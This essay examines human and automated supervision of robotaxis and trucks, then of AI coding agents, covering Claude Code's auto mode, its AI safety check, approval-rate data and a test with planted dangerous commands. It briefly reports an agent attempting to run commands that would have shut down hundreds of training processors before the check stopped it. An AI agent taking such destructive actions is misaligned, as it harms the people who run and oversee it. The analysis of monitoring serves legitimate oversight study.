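Tesla's first 17 federal crash reports cover July 2025 to March 2026, and every robotaxi involved had a monitor on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the crashes by cause. Other road users were responsible for eight, such as a bus that sideswiped a robotaxi at a red light. In seven, the automated driving system was driving when the car touched something, and in two a remote employee was driving.

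Five of those seven contacts were with a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck and a kerb. In each case a monitor was in the car to prevent such mistakes but did not intervene in time. The reports leave out collisions that monitors prevented, so they can't be used to calculate the share of collisions that monitors prevent.

Two of the 17 crashes caused minor injuries. A monitor sought medical attention after an SUV hit the back of a robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The other injury happened when a robotaxi hit the metal fence. It had no passengers, so the injured person was probably also a monitor.

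Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the federal reports include incidents that few human drivers would report, such as a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stationary car.

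Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July. At one crash every 57,000 miles, that distance would have brought six or seven crashes. By that month, Tesla had filed five further crash reports for its whole fleet, including cars with monitors. Removing the monitors therefore did not cause an obvious jump in crashes, though those reports covered crashes only up to mid-June. In one of them, a robotaxi in Dallas turned into a car park and hit a metal chain, much as another had done in Austin eight months before.

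The autumn figures, reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), include eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Only four happened on driverless taxi duty, all at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

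Tesla puts people in its cars for the more difficult driving, so we can't conclude that the test drivers made the Cybercab more dangerous. As of July, the company had not used faster routes without someone aboard. Keeping unsupervised cars slow reduces the harm from each error, which can justify removing a supervisor even if errors are no rarer, but this justification weakens as the cars move to faster roads.

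Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of Tesla, that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven, and counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal reports. Public data don't separate the mileage of cars with and without an employee aboard, so neither Tesla nor its critics can use them to show how removing the monitors affected the crash rate.

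Crash reports also omit errors that happen not to cause a crash. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA began evaluating the petition in October. A monitor who knew the limit could have intervened, but remote staff would probably have received no request for help.

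### Aurora's observer

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks and was concerned about prototype parts in them. Aurora said that the observer was unnecessary for safety and would not drive. The automated driving system remained responsible for the whole journey.

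PACCAR had different incentives from Aurora. It did not employ the observer, so an empty cab would not have saved it any wages, but a serious crash would have involved a truck it had built. By the formula for keeping a supervisor, PACCAR therefore had reason to want someone in the cab for longer.

Agreeing also cost Aurora little. Its trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). At an average of 55 mph, that takes 8,000 hours, so paying an observer $30 an hour for all of them would have cost $240,000. At the same wage, observers on 1,000 trucks running 12 hours a day would cost about $130 million a year.

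Aurora is now approaching that scale. In July 2026 it introduced trucks built with another manufacturer, International, that use cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles, as Lockridge reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). The engineering company Roush aims to be fitting out trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The haulage company Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system.

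Aurora calls the new trucks driverless, but it used the same word when an observer was in the cab, so the word alone does not show that the cab is empty. Aurora now depends less on PACCAR because it has a second manufacturer, which gives it less reason to accept one supplier's conditions.

Its competitor Kodiak still has safety observers on the same route. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak's trucks are completing the run without the observers taking control, and that the company plans to remove the observers by the end of the year.

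### Who can require a person on board

Tesla makes the car, writes the software and employs both the monitors and the remote staff, so no supplier could ask it to keep a person in the car, as PACCAR did with Aurora. Texas did not require Tesla to keep its monitors either. Tesla registers its driverless vehicles with the state, but Texas has no permit system like Nevada's, under which Tesla asked for 5,000 vehicles and was allowed 10.

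Under California's stricter rules, Tesla could not decide on its own to remove its safety drivers, because it needed a state permit to test without them. When Tesla removed the monitors from its Austin cars in January 2026, its Bay Area service still had safety drivers at the wheel, and the company had not applied for the permit. Musk has said that the Austin cars used more advanced software, so the law may not have been the only reason for the difference.

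The federal government has more influence over the vehicle than over its staffing. On the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is examining whether Tesla certified the car by treating some safety standards as inapplicable because it has no brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. Even if NHTSA concludes that Tesla was wrong, it could require changes to the car without requiring anyone to sit in it.

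Unions have sought laws requiring humans in self-driving vehicles. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters, that would have required a trained person in every self-driving vehicle weighing over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate such vehicles. The legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too.

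The department then wrote rules allowing companies to test heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed, and days later, in August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits, as Popa reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) also covers the dispute.

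The Teamsters want to protect jobs as well as road users, so they would have reason to keep a person on board even after that person had stopped preventing crashes. The vetoed bills had a similar weakness, because they would have required someone in the cab however reliable the truck became. But the companies are not neutral either, because they gain from an empty cab and may not pay for all the harm it causes. A rule that tied the supervisor's removal to a published crash record would address both problems, provided companies reported miles with and without a supervisor separately.

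## Safety after the driver left the car

Waymo publishes how many miles its driverless cars have covered and lists their crashes, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate, which they cannot do for Tesla's unmonitored cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the cars' crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

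| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

For the first three rows, Waymo gives only the percentages and the differences, but the totals follow from them.

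The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Almost half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the Waymo was probably in front in most of them. In the 6.1 million test miles covered by *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead only once, in a simulation. A safety driver could do little to prevent being hit from behind.

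### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate the crash rate of human drivers from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles and dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

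About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

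A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want to know how the Waymo compares with a sober professional driver. Waymo says no public data give both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types.

### Who checked the figures

Waymo's researchers did much of this work, but they published the method and two of the comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

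The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles. The gap was only two percentage points smaller when Waymo was compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment.

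The most independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. IIHS researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and its president said the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

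These studies compare Waymo's cars with people driving ordinary cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of removing safety drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than both human ride-hailing drivers and self-driving test cars with safety drivers. Cruise's driverless cars crashed much more often than either. The comparison is rough because each company had driven only about a million driverless miles or fewer, and the test cars came from several firms. But the two companies removed their drivers in the same city at about the same time and got opposite results, so Waymo's record is poor evidence about any other company's cars.

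It is hard to argue that Waymo should have kept its safety drivers. Employing them for all 271.3 million miles would have cost about $407 million, assuming an average speed of 20 mph and a wage of $30 an hour. If they had prevented half of the 183 injury crashes, each prevented crash would have cost $4.4 million in wages, and nearly all of the 183 caused no serious injuries. The drivers themselves could also have been hurt in the crashes they failed to prevent.

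### Deaths and freeways

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show how often they kill people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, they would still have two or fewer about a third of the time by chance. The national rate also includes fast roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

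Waymo agrees that it cannot yet test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This is encouraging, because a car that rarely injures people badly probably rarely kills them. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation represents the road.

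Freeways remain a large gap in the safety evidence. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off them after its cars had trouble in construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order came despite Waymo's good record on city streets and does not undermine that record. A company that removes its drivers on one kind of road still needs separate evidence before it does so on another.

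It is also hard to judge the value of remote staff from the crash record, because they were available throughout. Waymo says on its safety page that remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely, although it does not design its cars' requests to remote staff as a way to help avoid collisions. Remote staff may matter more for the problems that crash statistics omit. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Austin had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, such as blocked traffic and ignored police directions, but only two collisions in 2024.

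### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog that left cars waiting in the road for answers.

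The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city legislators that the cars had coped well at first. By evening they were encountering more dark junctions and sending more requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Video from the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

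An example with assumed numbers shows how such a backlog can develop. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 8,400 an hour. If 12,000 requests arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait about 26 minutes.

In reality the queue would soon stop growing, because a car waiting for an answer does not reach another junction. Suppose 800 cars produce those 12,000 requests an hour, one for every four minutes each car spends driving. Once 240 cars have stopped, the other 560 send only 8,400 requests an hour, which the agents can just handle. Each stop then lasts less than two minutes on average, but at any moment 240 cars are stationary, and some of them block others.

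But Waymo's agents probably received far fewer than 12,000 requests an hour. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. Requests may have come in bursts, and cars that never got across may have sent many more. Each answer may also have taken much longer than usual, since police were directing traffic at some junctions. At five minutes per request, the same 70 agents could answer only 840 an hour. The queueing model for remote staffing treats session length as fixed, but an emergency can increase both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

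The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, soon after the blackout. He speculated that Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests badly, which could cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Freeing a car at the back of a jam, for example, does not help until an agent also frees the one in front. He also wondered whether the cars had rejected everything the agents recommended.

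Smith questioned whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane until a person answers should count as fully driverless. He argued that it might belong in a lower category of automation, in which a person must be ready to take over. Waymo's cars steered themselves, but some could not get out of the way until a person answered.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. He was more worried about an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

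Waymo replied that its cars were designed to handle dark traffic signals, but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. It said it had coordinated closely with city officials throughout, and that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots.

City officials described much worse coordination. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. In January, a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers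 and blackout timeline* (2026). By the city's March hearing, the company was apologising. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) records that both sides agreed Waymo relied too much on first responders to move its disabled cars.

Koopman seems to be right about management. Waymo knew how many agents it had, and the length of the queue would have shown that they were falling behind. Taking cars off the road early would have reduced requests without changing the software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted the government to require backup remote staff for such failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman said that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

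Waymo's later record is mixed. Its cars contributed to gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and Lurie asked California for new standards covering emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo cut its fleet before heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. that day, which was closer to what Koopman had recommended. Still, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere.

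### Fewer confirmation requests

Waymo's main remedy after the blackout was to make its cars rely less on human agents. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now "refining them to match our current scale". It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively".

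Waymo may no longer have needed this precaution. The cars already had a sensible rule for dark signals, and by December they had far more experience than when Waymo introduced the checks. Waiting had also become dangerous, because a stationary car can delay a fire engine. Information about a power cut is an improvement because it helps the car distinguish a citywide outage from a single broken light or a signal its cameras have missed.

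Waymo may instead have dropped a useful check because it had become inconvenient. The size of the fleet affects how burdensome the checks are, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they prevent. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have crossed wrongly. Waymo has not published this figure, and it announced the change only three days after the blackout.

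Wages can't have been the main reason. At $30 an hour, a 30-second confirmation costs 25 cents. If a mistaken crossing did $200,000 of harm, the check would pay for itself by preventing one mistake in every 800,000 crossings, so it is well worth paying for on an ordinary evening when an agent is free. During the blackout, the main problem was the blocked road, and extra agents might have reduced the blockage by answering requests sooner.

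Waymo's explanation is therefore fairly convincing for citywide power cuts, but weaker as a general reason for fewer requests. A company could keep the checks when agents are free and let cars cross without them when the queue grows, if it has shown that the cars can cross safely. If it hasn't, it would do better to take cars off the road. In either case, the remote agents could do little for the cars stuck in the queue, so the agents were least useful on a day when the city badly needed the cars to move.

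Remote help can fail in an emergency even when there is no queue for it. In early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got into the Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the opposite side of an Austin street. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait in this situation, but three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo then passed it too, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

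The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane beside it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same, and nobody was hit.

The NTSB has not said why the agent made the mistake. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off, or answered too quickly, perhaps because of approval fatigue. The agent worked in the United States, so neither a foreign driving licence nor the extra network delay from the Philippines can explain the mistake.

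A safety driver would have had a much better view of the flashing lights. But people were driving the other five vehicles that passed the bus, so the car might have passed it even with a person at the wheel.

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses because of a software error. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that a software release from August 2025 sometimes wrongly classified a stopped Waymo as obstructing the bus, so the car moved off again to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and finished installing a fix on 17 November. Koopman doubts that this explains all the cases. He writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the cars in many of the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down.

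Remote agents probably could do little about that error, because nothing prompted the cars to request help. In the January case, the car stopped correctly and requested help, but the remote agent gave the wrong answer.

Federal regulators have since found that most of the school bus incidents they identified happened after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine why, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a conclusion, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident.

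Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and citations depend on someone seeing the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, but reports from Atlanta have depended on bystanders.

### Whether a car can reject a wrong answer

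The companies that replied to Senator Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo in Austin followed it. Its software had stopped the car, but the agent's answer led it to drive on while the stop arms were still out.

The companies' claim may still be true in a narrower sense. A car can check whether a path is clear, and the path past the bus was apparently clear. In its recall report, Waymo pointed out that the sensors and software that detect pedestrians keep working while a car passes a school bus. If a child had already been in the road, the car would probably have braked regardless of what the agent said.

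But drivers have to wait for a school bus because a child may run out from behind it. Eleven days later, a nine-year-old girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo hit her. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The braking probably made the impact much less severe but could not prevent it. A car that rejects advice only when its sensors show someone in the way can therefore accept unsafe advice.

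Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* notes that agents make major decisions about where a car goes even though they do not steer it. The Austin agent's answer to a question about a bus determined whether the car moved.

### Requesting help or waiting

Before the January incident, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times as likely as human drivers to pass a school bus illegally. That rate is compatible with Waymo's excellent injury record because most illegal passes hurt nobody.

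Bringing safety drivers back for a few hours on school days would have cost far less than bringing them back permanently. If Waymo hypothetically had 200 cars on the road in Austin for those four hours, the wages would be $24,000 a day at $30 an hour. Waymo would also have had to find and train 200 people for a part-time job.

Keeping the car stopped until the bus drove away would have been cheaper. Suppose Waymo's cars stop and request help at 1,000 school buses, 900 of which have active signals, and agents answer 99% of the requests correctly. The agents would wrongly let nine cars pass buses with active signals. If the cars always waited instead, none would pass illegally, but 100 would wait unnecessarily behind a bus with its signals off.

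Now suppose that, without an agent, the cars would wrongly drive past 45 of the 900 buses. The same agents, with the same accuracy, would reduce violations from 45 to nine. The value of a remote supervisor therefore depends on what the car would do without the supervisor's answer. On 12 January the car had already stopped, and it would have obeyed the law by staying there.

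## How AI coding agents stopped asking for permission, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Claude Code still showed a permission prompt before almost every file change or shell command. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* notes that these prompts limited unattended work and could interrupt longer tasks.

Answering a permission prompt takes only a few seconds, but the user has to be there to do it. Suppose an agent needs 45 minutes for a job and stops 40 times for permission, and the user answers each prompt in ten seconds. The answers add less than seven minutes, but the user has to stay at the screen for all 52 minutes, interrupted every minute or so. If they leave, the job stops at the next prompt.

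Many users got rid of the prompts themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Even if Anthropic had kept the prompts as its default, a large share of commands would have run without approval.

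### Approving less and interrupting more

Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

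This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that people were watching for dangerous errors. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but most interruptions seem to have been routine guidance. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident than average from the start.

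An interruption also has to come in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. But the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a terminal closely for that long.

A user who watches an agent instead of approving each action can't take back an email it has already sent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible one. Usually the user will have wanted that action. If not, a permission prompt could have prevented it, but interrupting the agent a few seconds later could not. Watching may therefore be a reasonable substitute for approving edits that a programmer can undo,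 but it is weaker supervision for irreversible actions, however attentive the user is.

People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's developer platform, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is probably right, but mistakes in a compiler are also harder to notice than mistakes in a single line of code.

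Some of the decline in supervision may have been harmless, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study doesn't report how many dangerous actions users caught under either way of working, so we can't tell how much safety they gave up.

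Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and called this gap a "deployment overhang". It also advised governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Five weeks later it introduced a way for users to work with far fewer approvals.

### Auto mode becomes the default

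Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, so the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic, edits inside the project folder skip this check because the user can review and reverse them later. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

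In auto mode, therefore, a person supervises only when asked. A robotaxi's software decides by itself when to ask, but with a coding agent, a separate model reviews the agent's actions before it takes them and helps decide when a person should look.

In May Anthropic extended the option to the Pro plan for individuals, and in June Anthropic (2026) made it available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On 14 August, less than five months after the first preview, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in.

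That exception lasted about six weeks. On 28 September, according to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode became the default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan, including Enterprise, and with every cloud provider. Users and administrators can still set a different default. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, according to the company's documentation.

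In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. But in Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic leaves automatic approval off by default for Enterprise customers. Their employees can turn it on unless an administrator forbids it.

At the end of September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some sessions that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, but on 16 October it returned them to manual mode. In that mode, because nobody is there to answer a prompt, any action that needs approval is refused unless someone allowed it in advance.

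Anthropic also encourages people to leave manual mode. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Another feature estimates how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled. In the February study, users granted more freedom over hundreds of sessions, but under the new default, users start with it. Auto mode is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have turned every check off, but a beginner who would have read the prompts loses a chance to learn which commands are dangerous.

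### Why Anthropic wanted fewer prompts

Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to reduce permission prompts. Business customers who use auto mode produce 25% more pull requests than those who don't, and a software company would want the feature even if it accounts for only part of that difference.

Anthropic's August announcement describes how customers use the extra freedom. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has code ready for review in the morning. The healthcare company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because tiresome prompts were pushing engineers to turn off permission checks completely. The automated check now blocks something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

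Anthropic also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours on large tasks. Customers who pay by the amount of text a model processes will spend more on an agent that works all night than on one that waits for approval. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its main non-Enterprise plans for the automated check, so they can have an agent's actions reviewed without paying extra or taking up a programmer's time.

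Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. They probably do trust it, and some of its failures would hurt them. Anthropic reports that auto mode's check once stopped an agent from running commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors while they were training AI models.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking without reading. In the spring, it reported a rate of 93%. If it measured both rates the same way, the share of prompts that users rejected more than halved in a few months.

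A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97% of the requests are reasonable, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. OpenAI's equivalent check for its programming agent, Codex, is automated, so boredom cannot explain why it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. The fall in rejections could also mean that the agent now makes fewer bad requests.

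Rejections are hard to interpret as well. Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action. Users who reject 3% of prompts will reject 30 of the 1,000, so at least 29 of those rejections are of safe actions. Users may have rejected those because they disliked the agent's approach or wanted to do the step themselves. Testing whether people catch dangerous commands requires showing them some.

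### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research company, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage.

Testers rejected 143 of the planted commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives this breakdown:

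| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's review to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so their errors overlapped with the check's. A human reviewer acting out of habit would therefore add very little to the check.

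People rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Mackworth's participants similarly missed more signals the longer they watched the clock. Some of this decline may be a selection effect, because people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. The check's results did not change with the length of the session.

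Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and costs a company $10,000 if it runs, and that a reviewer is paid $30 an hour. Each command then carries $1 of expected harm, and a ten-second review costs about 8 cents.

| Reviewer | Harm prevented per command |
|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17 cents |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5 cents |
| Automated check alone | 89 cents |
| Average tester, reviewing after the check | 0.6 cents |

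If there is no automated check, answering a permission prompt is worth the time early in the session but not after 50 prompts. Once the check is running, the average tester prevents far too little harm to justify the interruption.

Agents could also do more work under the check without more dangerous commands running. The check let through 116 dangerous commands where testers let through 910, so agents could attempt nearly eight times as many before more ran than under the testers. Completing 25% more pull requests is a much smaller increase, but a company that replaces one supervised agent with ten unsupervised ones running all night might exceed that margin.

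### Careful reviewers and habitual ones

Anthropic ran this test on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, but the gap was large enough that small design choices are unlikely to have reversed the outcome. A more important limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no data to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do real damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

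The refusal rate in the experiment on user-written permission policies was 60%, more than four times the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, so people can be much more attentive in other conditions.

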